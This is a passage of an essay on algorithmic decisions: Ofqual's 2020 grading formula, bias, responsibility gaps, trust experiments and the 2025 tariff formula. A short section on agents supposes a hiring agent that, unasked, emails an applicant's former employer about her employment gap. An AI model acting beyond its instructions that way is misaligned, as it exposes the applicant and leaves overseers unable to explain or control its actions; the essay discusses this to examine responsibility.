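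Teachers supplied the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved in each subject, and ranked the school's candidates in that subject. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggested that teachers compare pupils better than they predict grades. The predictions were generous. Teachers would have given the top grade, A*, to 13.9 per cent of entries, compared with 7.7 per cent in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

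For most pupils, then, Ofqual used the ranking and ignored the predicted grade. It started from the school's results in the subject over the previous three years and adjusted them for the ability of the new year group, which it judged by GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. For each grade, it calculated the share of pupils who should get that grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past pupils who reached the grade. The term q is the share of this year's pupils who would reach it if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar GCSE results, and p is the same figure for the school's past pupils. The match rate, r, is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could trace, using the lower of the past and present figures. If Ofqual could trace few of these results, the adjustment had little effect.

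Ofqual gives the example of a school with 35 candidates, where 42.7 per cent of pupils in earlier years had achieved a B or better. With q at 43.7 per cent, p at 38.3 per cent and r at 0.89, the prediction for 2020 is 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5 per cent, which is closest to 17 pupils. Repeating the calculation for every grade gives three A*s, five As, nine Bs and so on. Pupils receive these grades in the order their teachers ranked them, and the pupil ranked 35th gets a U, a fail.

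The grade his teachers had predicted for him made no difference. The formula calculated that about 3 per cent of the class would fail, and he was ranked last. A final step moved the grade boundaries nationally to keep each subject near its expected results, which might raise or lower the grade of a pupil close to a boundary. Very large drops were rare. According to Ofqual, 0.2 per cent of A-level grades, or roughly 1,400, were at least three grades below the teachers' prediction.

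Past results are a poor guide to a class of four, so Ofqual used teachers' predicted grades for the smallest groups and mixed them with the statistical prediction for slightly larger ones. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the numbers of current and past candidates, an average that stays close to the smaller number. For a school with 8 candidates this year and 24 over the previous three years, the harmonic mean is 2 ÷ (1/8 + 1/24), or 12. Teachers' grades counted fully up to a mean of 5 and not at all from 15, so their weight here was (15 − 12) ÷ (15 − 5), or 0.3.

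### Whose grades fell

Ofqual set 39.1 per cent of A-level grades, about 281,000, below the teachers' predictions and 2.2 per cent above them. A gifted pupil at a school with weak past results was especially at risk of being marked down. If nobody there had recently achieved an A*, she could get one only if her year group had better GCSE results than its predecessors or the national adjustment moved her up.

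Pupils in small classes did well. Of the schools entering pupils for Latin, 72.4 per cent had groups small enough for the teachers' grades to stand, compared with 9.1 per cent for mathematics. The share of Latin grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction, while in mathematics the difference was 0.4 points.

The type of school mattered too. These are the percentages of A-level grades at A or above:

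| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Rise in points | Rise relative to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.9 | 48.6 | 4.7 | 10.7% |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | 2.0 | 10.1% |
| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | 1.7 | 7.2% |
| Selective state | 36.0 | 37.2 | 1.2 | 3.3% |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5 | 20.8 | 0.3 | 1.5% |

Independent schools, which charge fees, gained far more percentage points than any other group, but relative to their starting level they gained hardly more than comprehensives. The colleges did badly by either measure, probably because they teach large groups and had to rely on the formula. Ofqual pointed out that results always change differently in different types of school, and found no evidence that its process had introduced bias.

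Ofqual tested whether the formula would predict grades wrongly for particular groups of pupils. The tests were not designed to assess whether it was fair to judge a pupil by the results of strangers who had attended the same school. Ofqual reported that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, a trial on 2019 data had placed more than 90 per cent of pupils within one grade of their real result. A pupil who needed an A for a university place and received a B would count as a success on that measure.

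### "A mutant algorithm"

Pupils received their grades on 13 August 2020. Four days later, after protests, the government let each pupil keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that their grades "were almost derailed by a mutant algorithm", as PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames 'mutant algorithm' for exams debacle* (2020) reported. He had earlier called it "robust" and "dependable", according to The London Economic.

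The word "mutant" implies a change nobody planned, but Schools Week's *Boris Johnson claims exams fiasco has been 'sorted out'* noted that the design followed government instructions. Ofqual's report cites a ministerial direction that overall results should, as far as possible, resemble those of earlier years. It also describes the unusually high results in subjects with small classes as a sign of the approach "operating as intended".

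Ministers' direction had largely settled how many pupils would lose out before anyone wrote a formula, and Ofqual's method then determined which ones. Teachers had predicted a B or better for 64.9 per cent of entries, while 51.1 per cent were awarded those grades in 2019. Returning to the 2019 figure meant lowering about 99,000 grades from B or above to C or below. Even a panel of sympathetic examiners working by hand would have had to lower the same number.

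Ofqual's own summary of the method refers to a "model" and to "standardisation", and never uses the word "algorithm". Pupils had made "algorithm" into a term of abuse, and Johnson borrowed it from them. By late August, he could agree with the protesters that the algorithm was to blame, and so avoid mentioning the direction his own education secretary had given. He would have found it much harder to adopt a slogan about the education secretary.

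Johnson's remark did not fool his opponents. The teaching union leader Kevin Courtney called it "brazen", and Labour accused Johnson of trying to avoid responsibility. Twitter users also blamed more than the software. Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2023), in *The algorithm will screw you*, examined the grammar of 18,239 tweets about the grades to see whom the writers presented as acting. The tweets variously gave that role to the algorithm, the government and Ofqual, in such varied phrasings that it was often unclear who was to blame. But grammar is an uncertain guide to what people believe, since someone who tweets that the algorithm will screw you may know who commissioned it.

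The heads of Ofqual and of the education department's civil service resigned. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, kept his post, and in January 2021 he wrote to Ofqual that teachers would assess their own pupils that year. HEPI's *The school grading drama unfolds in five acts* calls this "passing the buck to teachers". A minister can evidently deflect parents' anger onto teachers as well as onto a formula, as Rubel and his co-authors would expect from their account of agency laundering.

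Attacking the algorithm misled critics too, because it made teachers' grades look better than they were. Under those grades, a pupil with a cautious teacher could lose a university place to an equally good pupil with a generous one. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that schools with weaker past results saw the largest rises. This fits the complaint that the formula had held those schools back, but doesn't prove it, because they also had more room to rise. In *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021), Ed Humpherson of the Office for Statistics Regulation complained that public debate "veers between blind optimism" and "complete rejection". The regulator feared that public bodies would now avoid statistical models even where the models would help.

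### Bias that nobody put there

The exam grades fit the view that an algorithm is always somebody's judgement in disguise, since Ofqual recorded who decided what, and why. In *Algorithms Are Not Neutral* (2022), Catherine Stinson offers a reason to doubt that view. She argues against researchers who accept that data can be biased but deny that an algorithm can. Her examples are recommendation systems that use collaborative filtering, which suggests to each person what similar people have liked.

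A film service might have 1,000 customers who all liked the same comedy. Of these, 900 also liked a thriller, and 50 liked a drama in Tamil. A Tamil speaker joins and says she liked the comedy. The system suggests the thriller because more fans of the comedy liked it. It will do the same for the next Tamil speaker, so the drama gains few new viewers and the gap widens. This happens even though the records are accurate, each customer counts equally, and nobody at the company has an opinion about Tamil drama.

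Stinson argues that people at the margins of the data are often also at the margins of society, so a statistical tendency to favour what is common can lead to discrimination. The same can happen with a scoring tool. Suppose a learning algorithm must choose between two rules for sorting 900 applicants from a large group and 100 from a small one. The first rule is wrong about 10 per cent of the large group and 40 per cent of the small one, making 130 mistakes (90 + 40). The second is wrong about 15 per cent of each, making 150. An algorithm that minimises total mistakes will pick the first rule, and members of the small group will be four times as likely as members of the large group to get a wrong result.

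Unlike bubble sort and shell sort, which produce the same list, two learning algorithms can produce different winners from the same data. This is a problem for Domingos, who called algorithms mathematically incapable of bias, and it qualifies Gillespie's advice to look for values outside the algorithm.

Somebody still told the algorithm to minimise total mistakes instead of, say, the error rate in the worst-served group. That person may never have thought of it as a choice, since counting all mistakes equally is usual. It would be unfair to accuse her of disguising an opinion she never held, but reasonable to ask why she didn't check the results for the small group and to expect her to change the instruction once she knew those results.

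### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias took the doubt further in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing roughly how it will behave. The maker of an ordinary machine has this knowledge and passes it on in the manual, so an operator who ignores the manual becomes responsible. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own rules in response to situations the maker never saw, and in time neither maker nor operator can predict its behavior. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm such machines do. Society must either give them up, which he considers unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

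This argument does not apply to the exam formula or the Stanford formula, because neither learned anything and anyone could have calculated the results in advance. For machines that do learn, the argument's weak point is how much a person needs to predict. Suppose the delivery firm tests a learned model and finds that it wrongly rejects 3 per cent of good applicants. The managers cannot say which ones it will reject next year, but if 1,000 good applicants apply, they can expect to turn away about 30. If they use the model anyway, they have accepted those mistakes, and an applicant can ask them why.

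Some critics, including Rubel and his co-authors, therefore suspect that claiming a responsibility gap can itself be an evasion. The company may have known from the start that it could not predict what its system would do and gone ahead anyway. This reply is strongest when the company skipped tests or ignored their results. If it tested carefully and something happened that no reasonable test would have revealed, Matthias still seems right that blame would be unfair. Even then, the company might have to pay for the harm. English law makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for certain harm it causes even if the keeper was not careless, and a legislature could treat learning machines the same way.

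### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Most of the machines Matthias wrote about were still in laboratories. By 2026 companies were using language-model agents, programs that pursue a goal by letting a language model work out the next steps, such as opening a website or sending an email. Such an agent can take a step that nobody asked for.

The phrase "someone's choice in disguise" describes such an action less well than it describes a points formula. A manager chose the delivery firm's four-point penalty, and even a learned model would apply the same weights to every applicant until the managers changed it. Human choices still influence what an agent does but no longer determine it, and there may be no rule about the particular action that anyone could have chosen.

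The people who deploy an agent still choose its goal, the accounts it can use and how closely anyone watches it. They can be asked to defend these choices, but the choices bear less directly on the person affected than a four-point penalty does.

Suppose the firm's manager tells an agent to fill twenty interview slots by Friday, and the agent emails an applicant's former employer to ask about her eight-month gap. The manager can explain why she gave the agent an email account and what she tested beforehand, but she can't give the applicant her reason for contacting the employer, because she never had one.

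## Whether the word or the look of mathematics makes people trust a decision

If the delivery firm's applicant learns that an agent emailed her former employer, she will probably hear that "an AI" did it. Ten years earlier, the firm might have said "an algorithm". Researchers can test whether such words matter by describing the same decision to different people and changing only who or what makes it. They can also add a meaningless equation to a text and see whether readers rate it higher. Nearly all of these experiments ask people about decisions that affect strangers, and people who receive a score themselves may react differently.

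### A manager or an algorithm

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, asked 228 American online workers about decisions in an imaginary workplace. Each person read about one of four tasks. Some read that a manager made the decision, and others that an algorithm made it without human involvement. They rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was to the employee or applicant and how much they trusted the decision-maker to do the task well.

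Lee expected the answers to depend on the task. She thought of assigning maintenance work and scheduling café shifts as "mechanical" tasks, while choosing applicants for interview and evaluating call-centre staff called for "human" skills. In a pilot, 21 other people agreed, rating algorithms slightly better at the first two tasks and managers better at the last two. These are the average ratings from the main experiment:

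| Task | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Trust, manager | Trust, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling café shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating call-centre staff | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

People rated managers as fairer than algorithms at the human tasks, by 1.6 points for choosing applicants and 2.7 for evaluating staff. Lee had predicted the opposite, because algorithms leave less room for favouritism. For the mechanical tasks she found no significant difference, but with roughly 30 people in each group she could easily have missed a gap of half a point.

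Some of the participants' explanations are what O'Neil would expect. One person admitted to not knowing the algorithm that assigned maintenance work intimately, but was sure it was "more random and fair than a human's choice". Another wrote, "It has no bias." But a third objected that a job applicant "shouldn't be judged by science or mathematics", so the look of mathematics can also count against a decision.

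Participants also trusted managers without evidence. One thought "we have to assume" that a manager holds the position because he is more qualified, although the manager was hypothetical and participants knew nothing about him. If trusting an algorithm without looking inside it gives it unearned authority, these participants gave managers at least as much. Their reason was usually the manager's position, whereas for the algorithm it was consistency.

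The low ratings for the algorithm may have reflected doubts about how well it would work, rather than a reaction to the word. The call-centre algorithm judged employees by the content and tone of their calls, and in 2016 a reader could sensibly doubt that a computer could do this. Several readers said that it would misunderstand jokes or penalise someone for a few bad days. To isolate the effect of the word, researchers have to keep the system the same and change only its name.

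### Ten names for a machine

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) varied what they called a system in two experiments. In the first, they asked 397 people about systems under ten labels, including the three in the title. The label affected the properties people thought a system had, such as how complex it was, but not whether they thought it would do better than a human.

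The second experiment, with 622 people, partly repeated Lee's. It compared a human manager with a system described by one of six labels, using two of her tasks, assigning work and evaluating staff. When the task was evaluating staff, people rated "an algorithm" about 0.7 points fairer than "artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale and trusted it about 0.6 points more. They rated the system below a human manager under every label.

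This gives the critics some support, because changing the name changed people's opinion of the same arrangement. But it does not show that "algorithm" makes a decision more acceptable than it would otherwise be. These results suggest that a company that wanted its staff to trust their evaluations would do better to say "algorithm" than "AI", and better still to say that a manager had done them.

The paper's table of results also shows a statistically significant interaction between the label "algorithm" and the task, meaning that the word's effect on trust depended on the task. The paper's text does not discuss this. One possible explanation is that people have a fairly clear idea of how a machine might assign maintenance jobs, so its name makes little difference to them. They may find it harder to picture a machine judging a colleague's work. There, "artificial intelligence" may suggest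 something that tries to imitate a manager's judgement, while "algorithm" may suggest a fixed rule. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The gap of 0.7 of a point could be due to chance. If the 622 people were spread evenly over seven descriptions and two tasks, each group had about 44. Lee's ratings for the staff evaluation task had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points. With the same spread here, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be 1.3 × √(2/44), or about 0.28. A gap of 0.7 is 2.5 times as large, which would be fairly convincing if someone had picked the two labels in advance. But six labels make 15 possible pairs, and even if the labels had no effect, at least one pair would show a gap that large slightly more than one time in ten.

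Langer and colleagues found no effect of the label on procedural justice, which means how fair people think the procedure is, rather than the result. People usually judge this by whether a procedure treats everyone consistently, keeps out personal bias and lets them challenge mistakes. The finding is a problem for the critics, because they say the word "algorithm" makes a decision seem consistent and unbiased. If they were right, the word's effect should have been easiest to find in procedural justice.

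Lee measured fairness and trust with one question each, so nobody can tell what people meant by their answers. Asked how fair it is to an employee that an algorithm evaluates his performance, one person may be thinking about accuracy, another about dignity and a third about whether the employee agreed to it. A change of label could shift any of these, and several questions about separate aspects of fairness would help to show which one had moved. The answers are also noisy, but that matters less, because random noise widens the spread of answers within each group, which tends to hide a real difference rather than create one.

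The meaning of "trust" is no clearer. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a literature review which found that studies of automated decisions often define trust incompletely or not at all, and have no standard way of measuring it. Many leave out vulnerability, although trusting someone involves accepting a risk. A person who reads about a stranger's evaluation in a call centre and clicks on "5" doesn't take any risk.

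### Aversion and appreciation

For some years before anyone compared the labels, psychologists had been arguing about whether people rely more on algorithms or on other people. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than the human alternative. Four years later, Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation". In their experiments, people estimating quantities relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) presents the two findings as complementary.

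Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are less contradictory than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's had been given a number and told where it came from. The same person could easily trust a formula at first and abandon it after one bad forecast. Lee suggests that people judge an algorithm's errors more harshly because they believe it cannot learn from them. If so, an institution that relies on an algorithm's prestige has reason to hide the algorithm's mistakes. People who are scored rarely see anyone's result but their own, which makes mistakes harder for them to notice.

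Algorithm appreciation fits the critics' account better than algorithm aversion does. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) points out that people often express more confidence in an algorithm's advice despite knowing little about how it works. But Logg's tasks had checkable numerical answers, and an adviser that is good at estimating quantities might deserve the extra trust. Whether a gap in employment should lower an applicant's score by four points has no such answer.

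Experts tend to be more averse to algorithms than other people are, which may help to explain why the Stanford residents were so unimpressed with their formula. But many of the experts in Meehl's and Dawes's comparisons would have predicted better by following the formula, so distrust doesn't always reflect good judgement. An experiment that measures only whether people trust a system can't show whether they should.

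In 2019, Castelo and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an algorithm for a task they see as objective than for one they see as subjective. This gives institutions a motive for mathwashing, but it does not show that adding numbers is enough to make people see a decision as objective.

### What the larger reviews found

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. It expressed each result as d, the difference between people's responses to a machine and to a human, divided by the standard deviation. The average was −0.21, a slight preference for the human. If one person judged the machine and another judged the human, the first would give the lower rating about 56 per cent of the time.

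That average hides a great deal of disagreement. On the researchers' model, a new experiment could plausibly produce a d anywhere from about −1.2 to 0.8, so the next study might find strong aversion or strong appreciation without contradicting the review. Some of the variation follows a pattern that matters for scoring tools:

- In law and public safety, the average was −0.45, and in social welfare −0.40, compared with −0.12 in business operations.
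- When the machine had only limited autonomy, the average was −0.05, compared with −0.28 when it acted largely by itself.
- Compared with a human expert, the machine's average was −0.27, but compared with a non-expert it was 0.01.

Many of the critics' examples come from courts and welfare offices, which are among the places where people are least inclined to prefer a machine. They are therefore poor settings for an official who wants an algorithm to lend prestige to a decision. The second result complicates this, because many scoring tools in those settings only advise a judge or caseworker, and people hardly object to a machine in that role. The third result is consistent with Gillespie's doubt that algorithms have more authority than a respected expert.

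Attitudes have also changed. People's judgements of a machine's competence were clearly negative in the older experiments, but in those published since 2020 they averaged almost exactly zero. Their feelings about machines also improved but stayed slightly negative. Lee's participants answered in 2016, and someone who has since used a chatbot to summarise a meeting may find it less absurd that a computer could assess the tone of a phone call. Zehnle and colleagues also found smaller effects in more realistic studies, and suspect that some of the aversion comes from how researchers study it.

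*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies and sorted them by two conditions. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than people and the task did not seem to need personal attention (d = 0.27). When either condition failed, they preferred the human (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales as an example of the first case. Most decisions about people belong to the second. A rejected applicant, for example, may want somebody to know about the eight months she spent caring for a parent.

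The reviews contradict each other about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded worst to them, with an average of −0.83, compared with −0.24 for algorithms. The other review found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for algorithms. Only 13 of Zehnle's 440 results concerned robots, so a few unusual tasks could explain this. Comparing labels across studies has this weakness in general, because studies that use the word "robot" tend to ask about different jobs from those that use "algorithm". Only an experiment like Langer's, which keeps the job the same, can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the job.

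None of these reviews supports the simple claim that people trust a decision more because it comes from an algorithm. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments since 2020, concludes that the evidence also challenges simple accounts of aversion. But most of these experiments compare an algorithm with a manager or an expert, both of which sound respectable. The critics have a slightly different comparison in mind, between "algorithm" as a euphemism and the plain wording it replaces. People might well accept the delivery firm's letter about its algorithm more readily than the one admitting to the four-point deduction, even if they would have accepted "a manager did not select you" more readily still.

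### From "algorithm" to "AI"

Researchers' own vocabulary has changed. Dietvorst and Logg wrote about algorithms in 2015 and 2019, and the reviews of 2025 put "AI" in their titles, although almost half of the results in Zehnle's review concern what it classifies as algorithms. Legislation has changed similarly, from the American bill of 2019, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, to the European Union's law of 2024, the AI Act, which covers many of the same hiring and credit tools. This suggests that "AI" has replaced "algorithm" in many of its uses, as O'Neil observed, but the titles of laws and papers are weak evidence about what a bank or a school writes to the people it turns down.

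If institutions are switching from "algorithm" to "artificial intelligence", they are probably not doing it to sound neutral. Langer and colleagues found that people trusted "artificial intelligence" less than "algorithm" for evaluating staff. In *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) compared "algorithm" with another newer word, "chatbot", and people consistently preferred "algorithm" in two preregistered experiments. So the older word still seems to have some advantage over its successors, despite the exam grades and the newspaper stories. A firm may still prefer to say "AI" because investors like it, or because everybody else says it.

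### An equation that meant nothing

A label is only one way to make a decision look mathematical. Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and found his new colleagues using mathematics where simple logic would have been enough, apparently to impress. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he tested whether readers in social science were too much in awe of mathematics.

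Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read summaries of two real papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about how a prison record affects job seekers. To one of the two, chosen at random, he added a sentence containing an equation, which said that the researchers had developed a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects". The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither summary mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

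Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the summary with the equation 4.7 points more than the other one. The effect varied with the subject of their degree:

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
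| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

People who had read more than 100 research papers were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training can't evaluate the equation, but he did not test this, and he notes that mathematicians and scientists may differ from the other participants in ways besides their training.

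These are the people O'Neil worries about, educated readers who think more highly of work because it contains mathematics they cannot follow. The first row also fits her belief that her own training protects her. But the figures are imprecise. The average for the mathematics and science group could plausibly be anywhere from about −6 to 3, so a small effect on them is still possible. The figure of 13.9 comes from only 31 people and could be as low as 5 or as high as 22.

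The experiment also does not rule out a more innocent explanation. The added sentence contained an equation, but it also said that the researchers had developed a model. A reader who could not understand the equation might reasonably infer that they had done extra work and give them credit for it. Eriksson could have tested whether readers were responding to the symbols or to the suggestion of extra research by adding an equally irrelevant sentence in plain English to some of the summaries.

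Eriksson compares his finding with a 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. Their result supports the general idea that people admire technical material they can't judge. Nobody appears to have repeated Eriksson's experiment directly, but it would be worth doing with more people and a better control.

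Judging a summary of someone else's research is also very different from judging a decision about one's own job. Eriksson's readers had nothing to lose by being generous and no reason to suspect that the equation was nonsense. A teacher who could lose her job because of an equation has a much stronger motive to look for its flaws, whether or not she has the training to find them. The 4.7-point difference was also small, about 0.22 standard deviations, though it could decide between two conference submissions of similar quality.

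### The tariff formula of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, the US government gave the general public an equation to be impressed by. President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs, or import taxes, on most of America's trading partners. He displayed a chart of what each country supposedly charged the United States, counting trade barriers and currency manipulation as well as tariffs, and said that America would charge about half as much in return. The Office of the US Trade Representative published the formula behind the chart. With the signs arranged so that a trade deficit is positive, it is:

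tariff = (m − x) / (ε × φ × m)

Here m is the value of America's imports from a country and x is the value of its exports to that country, so m − x is the trade deficit in goods. ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1 per cent, and φ (phi) is the share of a tariff that is passed on to import prices. A tariff of 10 per cent with φ at 0.25 would raise import prices by 2.5 per cent, and with ε at 4 this would cut imports by 10 per cent. The formula gives the tariff that would cut imports by an amount equal to the deficit.

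The government set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so they cancel out and leave the deficit divided by imports. In 2024, the United States imported about $28.1 billion of goods from Indonesia and had a deficit of $17.9 billion. The deficit was therefore 64 per cent of imports, the figure shown on the chart as the amount Indonesia charged. Half of that is 32 per cent, the tariff Trump announced.

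This calculation doesn't include Indonesia's own tariffs. In the terms used for scoring tools, the announced target was another country's trade barriers, and the proxy was the US trade deficit with that country. A country with no barriers would still receive a high rate if Americans bought much more from it than they sold to it, perhaps because it grows coffee. Because the tariff was then halved, it would close only half of the deficit even if every assumption in the formula were right.

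James Surowiecki, a financial journalist, compared the chart with public trade figures the same evening and worked out that somebody had divided the deficits by the imports. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told him he was wrong and posted the official formula, which used Greek letters. Surowiecki was right, because the formula's two additional terms were set at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1 and leave only the deficit divided by imports.

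Two days later, the economists Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the formula made no economic sense and also used the wrong value for φ. A trade deficit depends on much besides trade barriers, including geography and investment flows. Since ε describes how buyers respond to import prices, φ should describe how a tariff affects import prices. Corinth and Veuger said the government had used a figure for retail prices, which rise much less because shops absorb part of the cost. The research the government cited put the effect on import prices at about 0.945.

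With that value, ε × φ is 3.78 instead of 1, so every result shrinks to roughly a quarter. Indonesia's 64 per cent becomes 17 per cent, and half of that is 8.4. The government had also set a minimum tariff of 10 per cent, so Indonesia's tariff would have been 10 per cent instead of 32. The original value, which happened to cancel the other parameter, looked like a technical detail but more than tripled Indonesia's tariff. Corinth and Veuger calculated that with the new value, no country's tariff would have exceeded 14 per cent.

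Publishing the formula made this second criticism possible. Surowiecki did not need the formula, because the tariffs and trade figures were public and he could try simple calculations until one fitted. But if the government had published only the tariffs, nobody could have known that it had confused retail prices with import prices, because φ cannot be worked out from the tariffs. If the inputs had also been secret, Surowiecki's method would have failed too. Houston's teachers were nearly in that position, because each had a score but no way to rerun the calculation.

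This favours the defenders' view that a written formula exposes the judgement in it, and it shows that the appearance of mathematics can backfire when some of the audience can check it. But the people who could check it here were economists and financial journalists, much like the readers in Eriksson's first row. Others may have taken the Greek letters as a sign that experts had worked everything out, and we can't tell how many did from how quickly specialists laughed at the formula.

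Seeing through the formula did not end the tariffs either. Trump suspended most of the higher rates a week later, after markets had fallen sharply, and introduced revised rates that August. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had relied on did not authorise tariffs.

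## Whether people accept scores they cannot inspect

An importer who thought the April 2025 tariff formula was nonsense still had to pay the tariff. People who receive scores are often in the same position, so their behaviour is a poor guide to their opinions. "Accepting" a score can mean three things. A person may believe the score is right or fair. She may comply with it, for instance by paying a bill she thinks is wrong. Or she may give up on contesting it because she can't find out how or can't spare the time. When the delivery firm's rejected applicant does nothing, the firm cannot tell which of these is the reason, or whether she knew there was a score.

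Critics who say that mathematics gives decisions unearned authority are making a claim about what people believe. Institutions usually record payments and appeals rather than beliefs, and a low number of appeals can be mistaken for evidence that people are satisfied.

### Passing and failing at random

Most of the label experiments asked people about decisions that affected strangers. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, came closer to real life by telling participants that an algorithm had judged them. The participants worked on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Amazon gives some of its workers a "Masters" qualification, which gives them access to exclusive and often better-paid work. It says only that it uses statistical models of workers' performance to decide who qualifies, so the participants were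 already subject to a score they could not inspect.

The researchers told 579 workers that the site was trying out a new algorithm for awarding the qualification. Each worker read a description of the algorithm, entered an ID and received a pass or a fail. The results were random, but the researchers explained this only after the workers had answered six questions about how fair the process was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

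Some workers read a description in which the error rate was about 6 per cent for every group, while others read one in which it was 10.7 per cent for women and 2.6 per cent for men, with similar gaps by age and race. Some read that the organisation published the algorithm's features and accuracy, and others read that it published nothing. The researchers also varied who had built the algorithm, whether it had learned its rules from data, and whether staff reviewed its decisions.

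Failing lowered workers' ratings of fairness by 1.03 points, and seeing that the algorithm's error rates were unequal across groups lowered them by 0.40. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, so these effects were about 0.69 and 0.26 standard deviations. A worker's own result therefore mattered more than two and a half times as much as evidence that the algorithm treated whole groups worse. Together, all the facts about how the organisation had built and used the algorithm explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

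Openness did not help on average. Workers who read that the organisation published details rated the process 0.15 points lower. That difference could easily be chance, but a benefit of even a tenth of a point is unlikely given the data. Unequal error rates lowered ratings by about half a point more when the organisation was open, so an organisation with a biased algorithm may benefit from secrecy. However, this was a weak test of openness because workers only read that the details existed and never saw them. All of them also saw a table of error rates, which is more information than most people who are scored get.

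Surprise, as well as self-interest, may help explain why workers who failed gave lower ratings. Of the 579 workers, 426 had expected to pass, and for them a fail was some evidence that the algorithm made mistakes, which was the subject of one of the six questions. But failing also lowered the ratings given by workers who had expected to fail, so surprise cannot be the whole explanation.

Workers who knew less about computers rated the algorithm 0.29 points less fair than those who knew more, which counts against O'Neil's view that people defer to mathematics they can't follow. People who know little about a system may be as likely to distrust it as to be in awe of it. But Wang and colleagues measured only what the workers believed. The workers had no chance to appeal and nothing to pay, so we can't tell what those who thought their result was unfair would have done about it.

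### Four ways to explain a refusal

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. It doesn't specify what that information should look like. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles of explanation. The delivery firm could use any of them in its letter to the applicant who scored 9:

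- **Input influence:** "Your employment added 8 points, your certificate added 5, and your gap in employment took off 4."
- **Sensitivity:** "If your gap had been six months or less, you would have got an interview."
- **Case-based:** "A previous applicant with four years' experience and a nine-month gap left us after five months."
- **Demographic:** "We interview 30 per cent of applicants in your age group."

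The researchers tested these styles on invented cases in which a computer refused somebody a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, or froze a bank account. In one online study, 325 people each judged twelve cases, and each person saw only one style of explanation or none. The style made little difference to whether they thought the process fair or the result deserved. In a second study, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same person, each with a different style of explanation. The style mattered in this study, and the case-based explanation did worst. The published statistics imply that style accounted for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in how fair people thought the lending process was, compared with 3 per cent in the first study.

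A real applicant usually gets one letter in one style, like the people in the first study. She can't know that a different letter would have included information on how to get an interview next time. A regulator who shows several drafts to a focus group may therefore find strong preferences that hardly affect how people react to the one letter they get.

In interviews with 19 people, Binns and colleagues heard objections that no style of explanation would answer. The participant whose words became the paper's title disliked judging a man by the success rate of people like him. Others accepted a refusal if the person could have done something about it, and one approved of telling a rejected borrower how much extra income he would have needed. One participant found the questions about fairness hard to answer, because "you can't really make a judgement about a computer". This person had stopped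 asking whether the decision was fair without coming to believe that it was.

The published tests seem mainly to compare styles of explanation with one another, which leaves open whether any explanation is better than none. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes another study in which people thought decisions were fairer when they came with clear reasons specific to the individual, whether a person or a machine had decided. The reasons also narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions.

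### Reasons that say nothing

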